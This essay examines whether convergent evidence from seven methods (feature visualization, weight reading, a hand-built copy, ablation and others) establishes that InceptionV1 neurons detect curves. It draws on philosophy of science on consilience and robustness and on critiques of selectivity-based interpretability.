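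The other twelve neurons in the top 20 had other functions, and the family also contributes to curve-like shapes, bumps and textures. Eight out of 20 would be more informative if compared with the share of boundary detectors among all 480 neurons in the layer. Ranking by weight also doesn't account for how often and how strongly the family's neurons fire, so a neuron with large weights from the family may still get most of its activation from elsewhere.

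### A network with weights set by hand

The most ambitious use of the weights was in "Curve Circuits", where Cammarata and colleagues built an untrained, artificial version of the network's path to the curve detectors and compared it with the original. Olah wrote the first version and Cammarata expanded it. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers.

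Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, summarised the method in the Alignment Newsletter. One author set the weights without looking at the original network, and the copy had about 50,000 parameters. It combines edge-detecting Gabor filters into rough lines, then those into cleaner lines and early curves, and then those into the full curve detectors. At each step, a shape's detector receives positive weights from detectors of simpler shapes that lie along its tangent, as in the 5×5 grid of weights between early and full curves.

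A program can fill in so many weights because the same few patterns recur at different angles. Shah estimated that this symmetry reduces what must be understood by a factor of about 50, which would bring 50,000 parameters down to the equivalent of about 1,000. The program's weights are probably more regular than the originals, since a program can rotate a pattern exactly, while the rotated versions in InceptionV1 are only approximate.

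Cammarata and colleagues tested both the natural and the artificial curve detectors on drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations, and the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones. The match shows that the method the group had read from the weights is sufficient to produce the tuning on those drawings. This was not obvious beforehand, because a description in words can sound complete and still omit a step that a working program needs.

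The researchers also set the weights without looking at the original while doing so. This matters because copying the stored numbers would have reproduced the behaviour without anyone understanding it. Olah called the copy a "clean room reimplementation", after the practice of rewriting a program from a description without seeing its code. But the same people wrote the description and built the copy, after studying the real weights at length. A stricter version would have given the description to someone who had never seen InceptionV1.

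Different circuits can produce the same tuning, so matching tuning cannot show that the copy and the original work in the same way. For example, one network could detect an arch by adding up short edges along it and another by adding up short curves, and both could respond similarly to clean drawings. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the proposed method therefore comes from its own weights, which contain the tangent pattern. The copy shows that this pattern can produce the tuning without the long tail, at least for drawings.

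Shah noted that the copy, unlike the original, was not robust to colours and textures. The hand-built circuit therefore explains the neurons' preference for certain angles and radii, but not their tolerance of changes in colour and texture. Part of that tolerance may come from connections that the hand-built circuit leaves out. The copy would presumably match the original much less well on photographs, where colours and textures vary widely, than on drawings.

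It is less clear whether the group also put the copy inside InceptionV1. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, wrote in *200 COP in MI*, a collection of open research problems, that the group inserted the hand-coded neurons and mostly recovered the original performance. He gave no figure and warned that the section might contain errors because image models were outside his expertise. The collection also lists, as an open problem, how much of the original performance a hand-coded curve detector can recover. His remark is therefore too weak to count as a result.

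### Edits to the network

"Zoom In" gave weight edits a central place in its case that claims about circuits are falsifiable. The group's published examples are much thinner than this argument would lead one to expect:

| Edit | Source | Outcome given | Figure given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks | Olah's talk | The network misclassified animals facing right | None |
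| Editing the weights of the dog-head circuit | Olah and colleagues | Planned for a later article | None |
| Ablating neurons' behaviour by editing circuits | *Curve Detectors* | Named as a technique | None |
| Editing curve circuits to remove combing from traced outlines | *Curve Detectors* | Thought possible | None |

Removing the head detector is the most interesting of these because the circuit lets us make a specific prediction. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, then join in neurons that respond to both directions. Neurons that detect a head with a neck receive positive weights from head detectors only on the side of the window where the head should be. If this account is right, removing the right-facing detector should make the network's answers worse for animals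 facing right and leave its answers for animals facing left mostly unchanged.

Olah gave no error rates and did not report what happened to left-facing animals, so readers cannot tell whether the edit had the selective effect that the account predicts. Removing any important neuron could cause some misclassifications. A full test would compare the errors for both directions before and after the edit, then repeat the comparison with an unrelated neuron removed. The account predicts only partial damage, because the network also has more direct routes from eyes, fur and snouts to the later head detectors, which bypass the two pathways. Without error rates, readers cannot judge whether the damage was as large as predicted.

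The nine articles in the thread do not include the promised study of the dog-head circuit. They also do not report how much worse InceptionV1 classifies photographs without its curve detectors, although DeepMind (2018) had already deleted neurons from image classifiers and measured how much accuracy fell.

### Measuring how much a circuit explains

A more direct test of the curve circuit would measure how much of the neurons' behaviour remains when only the proposed circuit produces it. In his list, Nanda suggests causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research. It replaces the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, and measures how much the network's behaviour changes. For 3b:379, this could mean keeping the activations of the line and early curve neurons from one photograph and taking all the other inputs from another. If the explanation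 is right, 3b:379 should respond much as before.

Nanda expected adapting the method to images to take considerable thought, because controlled inputs are harder to make for images than for text. Curves are an unusually easy case, since a program can draw two images that differ only in a curve's angle. But drawings alone would not be enough, because the hand-built copy already does well on them and is weak on colour and texture.

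Pruning also measures how much of a network a behaviour needs, by removing parts step by step and checking whether the behaviour remains. ScienceBlog's *Shrunken AI Models Reveal How the Brain's Visual Neurons Actually Work* describes how a team at Carnegie Mellon University and Princeton did this with models that predict the responses of visual neurons. They started with a network of 60 million parameters, trained smaller networks to imitate it, and repeatedly removed redundant filters. The final model for each neuron had about 10,000 parameters and still predicted that neuron's responses well. At that size, a researcher can trace how the model produces the neuron's preference.

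The team measured how well its small models predicted real responses, which is a stronger check than comparing the hand-built curve detectors with the originals on drawings. But a small network trained to imitate a large one can produce the same outputs by a different method, so a compact model, like the hand-built copy, shows only one way to get the behaviour. Pruning InceptionV1's original weights without retraining them would avoid this problem, because the remaining weights would be part of the network's actual circuit.

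## Why agreement between methods counts as evidence

Every method the group applied to the curve detectors can mislead, so the case for them depends on the results agreeing. The group's first article on the curve detectors put the reasoning in one sentence near the end: "If every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big." That conclusion follows only if four things hold:

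1. Each method would probably have given a different result if the claim were false.
2. The methods do not share a source of error.
3. The researchers would have noticed and reported results that disagreed.
4. All the methods test the same claim.

The group did not state these premises explicitly, and the premises hold to different degrees for the curve detectors. Philosophers and psychologists had debated most of them long before anyone studied the internals of neural networks.

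### An argument from coincidence

At the end of "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues compared their work to early microscopy. They wrote that microscopes languished for around fifty years until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, which contained the first picture of a cell. They saw no reason to be embarrassed by qualitative results about neurons, because Hooke's discovery was also qualitative and still changed science.

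The philosopher Ian Hacking gives a less encouraging history of the microscope in *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*. The instrument hardly improved after Hooke, and it became a toy for the wealthy. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat would not allow one in his laboratory. As late as the 1860s, scientists were still debating whether the globules they saw belonged to living tissue or came from the instrument. The globules turned out to be artifacts, but good pictures alone had not enabled anyone to tell.

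Hacking thought that modern microscopists can usually tell whether a structure is real or produced by the instrument, and his main example was dense bodies in blood platelets. These appear as small dots under an electron microscope, which might have been producing them. So a laboratory mounted slices of platelets on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares, photographed them with the electron microscope, then stained them and photographed the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots appeared in the same arrangement in both, even though one instrument relies on electrons passing through the specimen and the other on a dye re-emitting light. Hacking said it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if two unrelated physical processes kept producing identical patterns that were not in the cell. Richard Skaer, who ran the experiment, had expected to prove the dots were artifacts, but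 changed his mind within five minutes of seeing the pictures.

William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher and historian of science, called a related kind of reasoning the consilience of inductions. In an 1840 passage reproduced in *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning*, he used the term for cases where inductions from quite different classes of facts had "jumped together". He said he knew of no hypothesis with this kind of support that had later proved false. His example was Newton's theory of gravitation, which Einstein's theory has since replaced, so even an impressive consilience can leave a theory wrong in places. As Coko explains, John Stuart Mill rejected the inference altogether, denying that a hypothesis's ability to explain different classes of facts was an argument for its truth.

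Whewell added the useful condition that facts count most when they are of a different kind from those the hypothesis was made to fit (1858 wording, quoted in a mailing-list post titled *Consilience*). Among the evidence for curve detectors, the weights come closest to meeting this condition. The Circuits group wrote that it had understood the basics of these neurons at first glance, from pictures. The 5×5 grid of weights also contained an arc, though nobody had chosen the label "curve" to explain those weights.

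Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, explained with simple probability why several weak arguments can support a conclusion better than one careful chain of reasoning. Suppose each step of an argument has a probability p of being wrong, and that the errors are independent. Then

probability that all m steps of a chain are right = (1 − p)ᵐ

probability that all m separate arguments are wrong = pᵐ

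An argument that traces a curve detector back to the pixels is a chain, because the labels in each layer depend on the labels in the layer before. If the chain has five layers and each has a 10% chance of error, a figure invented for illustration, the whole chain is right only 59% of the time. Three arguments that each fail 41% of the time would all fail in only 7% of cases. This second calculation, which uses Wimsatt's formula, holds only if the arguments fail independently.

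### Methods that could have disagreed

Agreement between methods is not evidence for a claim if the methods would have agreed even if the claim were false. For example, a procedure that produced a picture of a curve for every neuron would support the claim that 3b:379 detects curves, but it would also support the same claim about a fur detector.

Psychologists had faced this problem in personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, required that different methods of measuring one trait give similar results (convergent validation) and that measurements of different traits differ (discriminant validation). To check both, a researcher measures several traits with several methods and compares all the correlations.

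One of their examples came from a 1934 study of school children. When classmates rated each other, the ratings for courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74. Courtesy scores from a word-association test had a correlation of only 0.13 with the classmates' courtesy ratings and 0.14 with their honesty ratings, so the test did not distinguish the two traits. Most of the 0.74 probably came from the act of rating, since a child's general reputation affects every rating, but anyone who saw only that figure might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

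The equivalent for a neural network is to apply the same methods to several neurons. Feature visualization distinguishes them well, producing curves for 3b:379, contrasts of texture for the high-low frequency detectors, and cats and cars for 4e:55. The published tests with drawn curves are less informative on this point because they concentrate on curve families. It would help to know how the other 470 neurons in mixed3b respond to the same arcs. Circle detectors should respond a little, but if many unrelated neurons responded strongly, the heatmap for 3b:379 would be much less distinctive.

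The choice of label also affects how easily a false claim passes. Most photographs of objects have a curved outline somewhere, so "the picture contains a curve" is a weak test. The group used a stricter one, in which the curve had to have the right orientation and cross most of the picture. An unrelated neuron would be far less likely to pass this test by luck.

### What a shared error costs

A small calculation shows how much the strength of evidence from agreement depends on whether the methods share a source of error. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the curve detectors.

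Suppose a true claim always passes a type of test, and a false claim passes it 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Passing one test gives a ratio of 1 / 0.2 = 5. If four such tests are independent, a false claim passes all of them with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, and the ratio is 1 / 0.0016 = 625.

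Now suppose that, if the claim is false, there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that makes every test pass. The probability that a false claim passes all four becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0016 = 0.10144

and the ratio falls to about 10. Adding more tests with the same flaw does almost nothing:

| Tests passed | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 7.4 |
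| 4 | 625 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 390,625 | 10.0 |

A sceptic who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand would end up at nearly 99% with a ratio of 625, but at only about 52% with a ratio of 10. The ratio in the last column can never exceed 10, because the flaw alone lets one false claim in ten through. One extra test that the flaw cannot affect would multiply the ratio by five, to about 49, which is much more than four more tests of the existing kind would achieve.

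Wimsatt described a case in which models agreed because they shared unrealistic assumptions. Biologists disagreed over group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups of organisms as well as on individuals. Michael Wade surveyed twelve mathematical models, and almost all of them predicted that group selection would rarely matter. But in his own experiments on flour beetles, it was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection. Wade then found five unrealistic assumptions that many of the models shared. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Each assumption alone made group selection look weaker.

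Some of the biologists who built these models were sympathetic to group selection, so a shared wish for the result cannot explain why the models agreed. Wimsatt blamed common habits of simplification, above all treating a group as a mere collection of individuals, and called the resulting agreement illusory robustness. Olah's group could likewise have been fair-minded and still have used seven methods that were biased in the same direction.

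### What the seven methods share

All seven arguments concern the same network. For a claim about InceptionV1 this does no harm, since the network is the specimen, as the platelet was in Hacking's example. The arguments also come from one group of researchers, who had the label "curve" in mind before they ran most of the tests. Other dependencies are less obvious:

| Method | Where human judgement enters | Relies on optimised images? | Activations covered |
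|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Naming the finished picture | Yes | The extreme |
| Top dataset images | Naming what the photographs have in common | No | The extreme |
| Labelled photographs | Sorting by categories fixed in advance | Yes, to define a "curve" | All levels |
| Drawn curves | Choosing which shapes to draw | No | From silence to 24 standard deviations |
| Rotated photographs | Choosing the starting photographs | No | From strong to silent |
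| Weights in and out | Labelling the earlier and later neurons | Yes, for the labels | None, as no image is needed |
| Hand-built copy | Designing it from an understanding of the circuit | Indirectly | Drawn curves |

Feature visualization is only one of the seven arguments, but Cammarata's labels, the attribution pictures and the readings of the weights all depend on it. If it gave a false idea of early neurons, several lines of evidence would be wrong together. The group also tested the curve detectors in mixed3a with drawn curves, so those detectors' labels, at least, do not rest on optimised images alone.

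Optimised images and the photographs that excite a neuron most are the least independent pair of methods. Olah and colleagues considered this pair "already quite a strong argument" for a neuron's function, because optimised images show what causes the neuron to fire and the photographs show how it behaves in practice. Together they deal with the clock problem, but both cover only the top of the neuron's range. If 3b:379 fired moderately for some kind of fabric, neither method would be likely to reveal it, however well the two agreed. The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues about extremes applies to both methods for the same reason.

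The weights and the images are the most independent lines of evidence. A researcher can read the 6,400 weights into 3b:379 without choosing a photograph, setting a regulariser or deciding which activations count as strong. The errors of one approach, such as being misled by a clock in a photograph, have no obvious counterpart in the other. Because a neuron's response to any image follows mathematically from the network's weights, correct readings of both must agree. It is hard to imagine mistaken readings of both happening to agree on an arc at a particular angle.

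The next test used drawn curves, which don't depend on the optimiser or on anyone's labels. The researchers chose to vary angle and radius because earlier evidence from photographs had suggested that those properties mattered, but the results did not depend on that evidence.

The hand-built copy by Cammarata and colleagues is harder to assess as evidence because they took its mechanism from the weights, so its agreement with those weights is partly by design.

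### The trouble with defining independence

So far "independent" has loosely meant that methods are unlikely to go wrong together. Campbell and Fiske said that independence is a matter of degree. In their account, agreement between very similar methods shows only that a measurement is repeatable, while agreement between very different methods shows that it is valid. If a researcher optimises the same image from ten random starts, agreement among the results mostly shows repeatability.

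Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* argues that the precise definitions philosophers have offered all fail when applied to real science. His main example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a liquid. Robert Brown saw it in 1827 in the pollen of one plant, then in other pollens and in ground-up minerals. The physicist Jean Perrin later cited this variety of experiments as evidence that the liquid consists of moving molecules.

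The simplest definition says two results are independent if learning one does not change the probability of the other. Brown's experiments don't meet it, because seeing one kind of pollen jitter makes it more likely that another will. Wimsatt's version requires the methods' failures to be independent. Brown's experiments fail that too, because the same lighting or the same way of suspending the particles could have spoiled several at once. A third version requires each result to support the hypothesis equally strongly whether or not the other is known, but a tenth kind of pollen adds less support than the first. Schupbach did not think that requiring only "partial independence" would fix these definitions, since some of the experiments that most strongly supported Perrin's case were far from independent.

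These objections also apply to the curve detectors. Anyone who has seen the optimised image for 3b:379 will expect the neuron to fire for a drawn curve, so the two results are not independent in the simplest sense, though the drawing still has some use.

Schupbach instead asks which rival explanation a new method could eliminate. A method adds something if the favoured hypothesis would explain its success well, while a rival that has survived so far would explain its failure well. Mineral dust was a good test, even though the experiment was otherwise almost the same as the one before, because the dust should have stayed still if a vital force in pollen caused the motion.

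He made this more precise with a measure of explanatory power that he had developed with Sprenger. For a hypothesis h and an observation e,

E(e, h) = [P(h | e) − P(h | not e)] / [P(h | e) + P(h | not e)]

which runs from −1 to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "curve detector" and "clock detector" are the only candidates for 3b:379 and equally likely at the start. A curve detector would fire for a plain drawn arc 90% of the time and a clock detector 10% of the time. If the neuron fires, the probability that it is a curve detector rises to 0.9, and if it stays silent the probability falls to 0.1. The curve hypothesis explains firing with a power of (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the clock hypothesis would have explained silence equally well. The drawn arc therefore separates the two, as another photograph of a clock would not.

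Sorting the group's results in this way gives a more useful picture than counting methods:

| Rival explanation of 3b:379 | Result that counts against it | What remains of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| It detects clocks | It fires strongly for a plain arc | Very little |
| It detects any edge at the right angle | Its best response grows as a corner becomes an arc | A weaker response to edges, which the group accepts |
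| It responds to curves only in artificial images | Photographs that fire it strongly show curves | Very little |
| The arc in its weights is an accident | Other neurons in the family have the same arc, rotated | Very little, though the clearest examples were hand-picked |
| It has a second function at moderate activations | Attribution pictures show faint curves in many unexplained photographs | A good deal, as 45% of its expected value came from images without a suitable curve |

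The approach also shows why some large collections of evidence are weak. None of the 362 shapes that Pospisil and colleagues showed to a unit in AlexNet ruled out the alternative explanation that the unit detected lines at one angle. Shifting the shapes tested that explanation better than hundreds more shapes could have.

Ruling out rival explanations also has a weakness, since a researcher can only test the ones somebody has thought of. Reading the weights reduces the risk of missing one, but the many small weights that nobody has explained could still support an explanation that nobody has considered.

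### What happens when results disagree

Agreement is also weaker evidence if researchers leave out results that don't fit without saying so. Whewell admired how Newton handled such a result. Newton's idea that gravity holds the Moon in its orbit required the Moon to fall sixteen feet from a straight path in a certain time, but his first calculation gave thirteen. Whewell wrote that a man in love with his own idea would have found some probable cause for the difference. Newton instead took it as a disproof and put the idea aside.

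The idea was right, so the calculation must have been wrong. Wimsatt made the general point that when two measurements meant to capture the same thing disagree, either they are measuring different things or at least one instrument is distorting the result. Finding out which can teach a scientist about both the thing and the instruments, but only if the scientist knows enough about the instruments to locate the fault.

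The group faced a disagreement of this kind when the neuron fired for photographs that Cammarata had labelled as having no curve. Unlike Newton, the group kept its hypothesis and blamed the labeller. The attribution pictures give this explanation some support, but if every unexpected response counts as a curve that a person missed, no photograph can count against the hypothesis. To avoid this, the group could have mixed the disputed images with others that did not make the neuron fire, then asked new labellers to look for faint curves in all of them.

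The group published a good deal that was awkward for its case, such as the gaps in the family's coverage and the 55% figure. A group that wanted only a tidy story would have left these out. But the thread lacks the precision-recall plot and the promised edits to the dog-head circuit.

Selecting which neurons to study is a more serious worry than selecting which results to report. The group chose the curve detectors as its test case partly because they were easy to study. Under the illustrative numbers above, a wrong description of a neuron would pass four independent tests 0.16% of the time. If each of the 480 neurons in mixed3b were given a wrong description, we would expect fewer than one to pass all four. With the 10% shared flaw, about 49 would pass, and a researcher who presented only those would appear to have a very strong case. A family of ten neurons that prefer the same shape at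 different angles, with weights that rotate to match, is much harder to get by picking the best of many chance results.

Looking only for agreement carries the opposite danger of missing something real. Wimsatt described how scientists sharpened satellite pictures of Mars by combining many images, which cancelled out random noise and made steady features clearer. The procedure also removed Mars's moon Deimos, because it was never in the same place twice. The scientists knew the moon was there and adjusted the program to recover it. A researcher who trusted only what every method showed could likewise dismiss a rare second function of a curve detector as noise if it appeared in only a handful of photographs.

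### One word, several claims

The seven arguments for "curve detector" are less convincing together because, to some extent, they support different claims under the same name. The claim has four parts (causality, generality, purity and family), and only a few of the seven methods support each one. Purity is the part most in doubt, and the methods that support it could easily miss a violation.

The arguments also concern different neurons. The labelled photographs concern only 3b:379, the clearest rotating weights concern four detectors, and the hand-built copy concerns the whole family. Evidence about one neuron applies to the others only if the family is as uniform as it looks.

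The methods agree on the angle each neuron prefers, which is more specific than agreeing on a word. The optimised image shows a curve at a certain orientation, and both the drawn curves that activate the neuron most strongly and the arc of positive weights have a similar orientation. If the methods' angles were unrelated, two of them would fall within 18 degrees of each other only one time in ten, because that window covers 36 of the 360 degrees. Two further methods would both match the first by luck one time in a hundred. This resembles Hacking's grid, where it mattered that each dot was in the same place in both pictures.

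When different methods find the same preferred angle for a neuron, they are measuring the same oriented feature. That feature need not be a curve, since a detector of corners or cup rims would also have a preferred angle. The evidence that it is a curve comes from comparing the neuron's responses to curves with its responses to corners and edges, and from how later neurons use its output.

### The standard borrowed from neuroscience

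Olah and colleagues' claim to have met the standards of neuroscience is only as strong as those standards. Three years before the thread began, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested them in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and early Atari game consoles. Engineers designed the chip, so people know exactly how it works. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

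Jonas and Kording removed a chip's transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study damage to a brain. Some removals stopped only one of the games. These transistors perform small general operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be wrong to conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording also plotted tuning curves and found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although these transistors had no direct role in setting it. The results looked like published neuroscience but did not explain how the chip processes information.

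Agreement between a lesion study and a tuning curve is weak evidence if both methods readily suggest a role for a transistor that has no such role. Transistors in a chip can appear tuned to brightness, which is a reason for caution about any neuron described only from a plot of its responses to one property. The tuning curves for 3b:379 have better support because the researchers also tested shapes that would have activated the neuron if its description were false, and used other methods besides tuning curves.

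The larger difference is that Jonas and Kording deliberately relied on the kinds of data neuroscientists can collect, whereas Olah's group worked out a mechanism from the network's connections. That is closer to how an engineer would explain the chip, by showing how transistors form gates and gates form an adder. The group's case is therefore strongest where it departs from ordinary neuroscience. The microprocessor study is a reason for caution about the part closest to neuroscience, which describes neurons by the stimuli that excite them.

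The microprocessor is a useful test because its designers know the right answer. Hacking made a similar argument with the lettered grids from his platelet example. Manufacturers draw a large grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. The tiny disc shows the original letters under a dozen kinds of microscope. Because people made the grid, they know what a sound instrument should show, and when an instrument shows it, they can trust that instrument a little more with unknown objects.

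Researchers could test the Circuits methods on a network whose detectors are already known. Geirhos and colleagues built such a network to deceive feature visualization, and the method failed on it, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as deceptive as their hidden circuit. The hand-built curve detectors would be a fairer test. Researchers could run the optimiser on them, collect the photographs that activate them most strongly, and ask someone who does not know how the detectors work to describe them from the results. They could repeat this with an artificial neuron built to fire strongly for curves and moderately for fur. How often the methods revealed the response to fur would be a direct estimate of how strongly their agreement supports the claim that a neuron responds to only one feature.

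## Whether the standard was too informal

Even when several methods give the same result about what a neuron detects, they may not show whether the neuron matters to the network. Seven months after "Zoom In", Leavitt and Morcos (2020), then at Facebook AI Research, raised this problem in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* as part of a wider criticism of their field. They argued that people who study networks trust their intuitions too much and test them too little. They listed Olah's articles of 2017, 2018 and 2020 among work that makes claims "based solely on visualization or qualitative properties".

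### The charge

Leavitt and Morcos complained above all that interpretability papers rarely state a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. Such a hypothesis needs a null hypothesis, which describes what the results would look like if the researcher were wrong. They used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer, to show what can go wrong without one. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, and many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps often resembled the output of a simple edge detector. Edges look important to people, so the maps seemed sensible whether or not they reflected anything about the network.

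A similar control would help with the Circuits group's attribution pictures for 3b:379. Mixed3a has many detectors for lines and early curves, so a photograph of a clock might produce a picture with a curve in it for many later neurons, including some unrelated to curves. *Curve Detectors* shows no attribution pictures for an unrelated neuron on the same photographs, so it is hard to tell how much the curves in these pictures come from 3b:379 and how much from the photographs. This weakens the group's argument that Cammarata missed faint curves when he labelled the images, because that argument relied on the pictures.

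Leavitt and Morcos also thought that a striking picture makes people feel they understand a neuron even when the picture is unrepresentative. They borrowed an example from Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher. Suppose a neuron responds to random noise, in which every pixel varies independently around grey. The single most probable image is a plain grey square, so an optimiser might return that as the neuron's ideal image, but actual noise never looks like it. A window of 91 by 91 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 24,843 numbers. If each has a standard deviation of 1, almost every noise image lies about √24,843 ≈ 158 units from the grey square. The curve detectors don't have this problem, because the photographs that strongly excite them resemble the optimised images.

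Inspecting pictures also lets a researcher choose which neurons to show, which images to sample and how to describe them. Leavitt and Morcos compared this to a Rorschach test, in which people see in an inkblot what they already have in mind. A researcher can pick favourable examples without intending to.

The most serious part of the charge concerns inferring a neuron's importance from its selectivity (how much more it responds to some things than to others). A clear picture of what excites a neuron encourages people to assume that it is responsible for a distinct part of the network's behaviour. None of the group's seven arguments tests that assumption.

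### Do networks need selective neurons?

Leavitt and Morcos could cite experiments in which selective neurons turned out to matter less than people expected. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored how strongly each unit in three networks preferred one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. The score is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's loss rose.

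If selective units were more important to a network, removing them should have done more harm to its performance. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. The early layers accounted for most of that negative correlation. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

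Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging over all classes hides the loss of accuracy on particular ones. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Removing a unit for waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. In a network trained on ImageNet, removing a unit for wheels reduced accuracy most on classes of objects for which wheels are an important part.

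Zhou and colleagues also searched for the units whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing the top five lowered it by about 28% on average, while removing units at random had almost no effect. Some of that difference may come from the search, which would also pick units that looked important only by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the result for the bed unit, since the researchers tested each place on 200 images and a 23% drop is about 46 of them.

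Ablation has a weakness in the other direction too. If several neurons carry the same information, removing one may change little even though the information is essential. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed how networks learn by adding selectivity to the quantity that training reduces:

loss = classification loss − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. In one network, a penalty reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level and lost only about 2% in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network, to about 25% in the worst case for the first one. In the penalised networks, the most selective combinations of units they could find had also become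 less selective, which suggests that the selectivity had not just moved from single units to combinations.

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found a possible reason why networks learn class-selective neurons even if they do not need them. In a 50-layer network, class selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the training images, then receded in all but the last group of layers. Penalising it from the start damaged learning, while penalising it from the fifth pass onward made little difference. They concluded that many class-selective neurons in a finished network are left over from early training, although those in the last group of layers stayed important throughout.

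All of these experiments except Zhou's tests of alignment with visual concepts concern preference for a class, which is different from detecting a curve. A curve detector fires for clocks, wheels, cups and many other things. If, for example, its average activation were 12 for clocks and 8 for everything else, its class selectivity would be (12 − 8) / (12 + 8) = 0.2. So a perfect curve detector could count as unselective. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured selectivity for features and did not know whether their results would carry over.

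Ablation gave the opposite result for orientation selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing the units most selective for the angle of a line hurt accuracy more than removing the least selective ones. Orientation is much closer than a class such as "bedroom" to what 3b:379 detects, so the work on class selectivity gives little reason to think that curve detectors are unimportant. That work does show that a neuron's responses are not enough to establish its importance.

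### From a vague claim to a test

To show what they wanted instead, Leavitt and Morcos took one idea and rewrote it four times:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function | "Foundation" is so vague that no result could refute it |
| Weak | If feature selectivity is important, we should find feature-selective neurons | An experiment could refute it, but finding such neurons does not show that they matter |
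| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | It concerns a cause and names an experiment |
| Strong | Removing curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If networks rely more on features spread over neurons, removing a curve direction should do more damage | It also predicts which images suffer and by how much, and it includes a rival |

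The claim in *Zoom In* that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks is close to the top row. The claim that 3b:379 detects curves is more specific than the second row, because it names a stimulus that anyone can draw. But it is still a claim that a certain kind of neuron exists. *Curve Detectors* was meant to persuade sceptics that "at least curve detectors exist".

To run the strong test on InceptionV1, a researcher would first use drawings to measure how much each curve neuron prefers curves to other shapes. The next step is to set one neuron to zero everywhere and compare the loss of accuracy on photographs of round objects with the loss on other photographs. Removing a direction instead of a neuron takes a little algebra. If a is the list of activations at one position and d is a direction of length 1, then

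a′ = a − (a · d) d

removes the part of a that lies along d. Take two neurons with activations (3, 1) and the direction (0.8, 0.6). Then a · d = 2.4 + 0.6 = 3, and a′ = (0.6, −0.8). A ReLU never produces a negative value, so this edit gives the next layer an input that it would not receive in ordinary use, and some of the resulting damage might come from that.

Nobody seems to have published this test for curve detectors, although researchers have carried out parts of it. Zhou and colleagues removed single units and found the damage where the units' preferences predicted it, but those units detected objects and parts of objects rather than curves. Gorton found learned features in InceptionV1 that respond to curves and are spread over several neurons, which makes them obvious candidates for d in the second half of the test. Gorton's tests with drawn curves show what these features respond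 to, but not how much accuracy the network would lose without them.

A recent experiment on vision transformers, a different kind of network, has nearly the right form. *I Walk the Line* (2026) studies attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between patches of an image. The researchers removed heads that are sensitive to whether a contour continues smoothly, then measured how much worse a probe (a small classifier trained on the network's activations) became at telling which parts of an image belong to the same object. From this drop they subtracted the drop on scrambled versions of the images, which provide the null hypothesis that Leavitt and Morcos found lacking in other work. However, the main comparison shows the layer with the most selective effect in each model, which makes an effect easier to find, and the experiment measures the probe's accuracy rather than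 the network's own.

There is also some reason to expect that InceptionV1 would perform worse without its curve detectors. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports that when researchers suppressed one kind of image information at a time, convolutional networks were especially sensitive to the loss of local shape. A curve 60 pixels in radius is a local shape. Because the experiments altered only the images, they cannot show which neurons carry the information.

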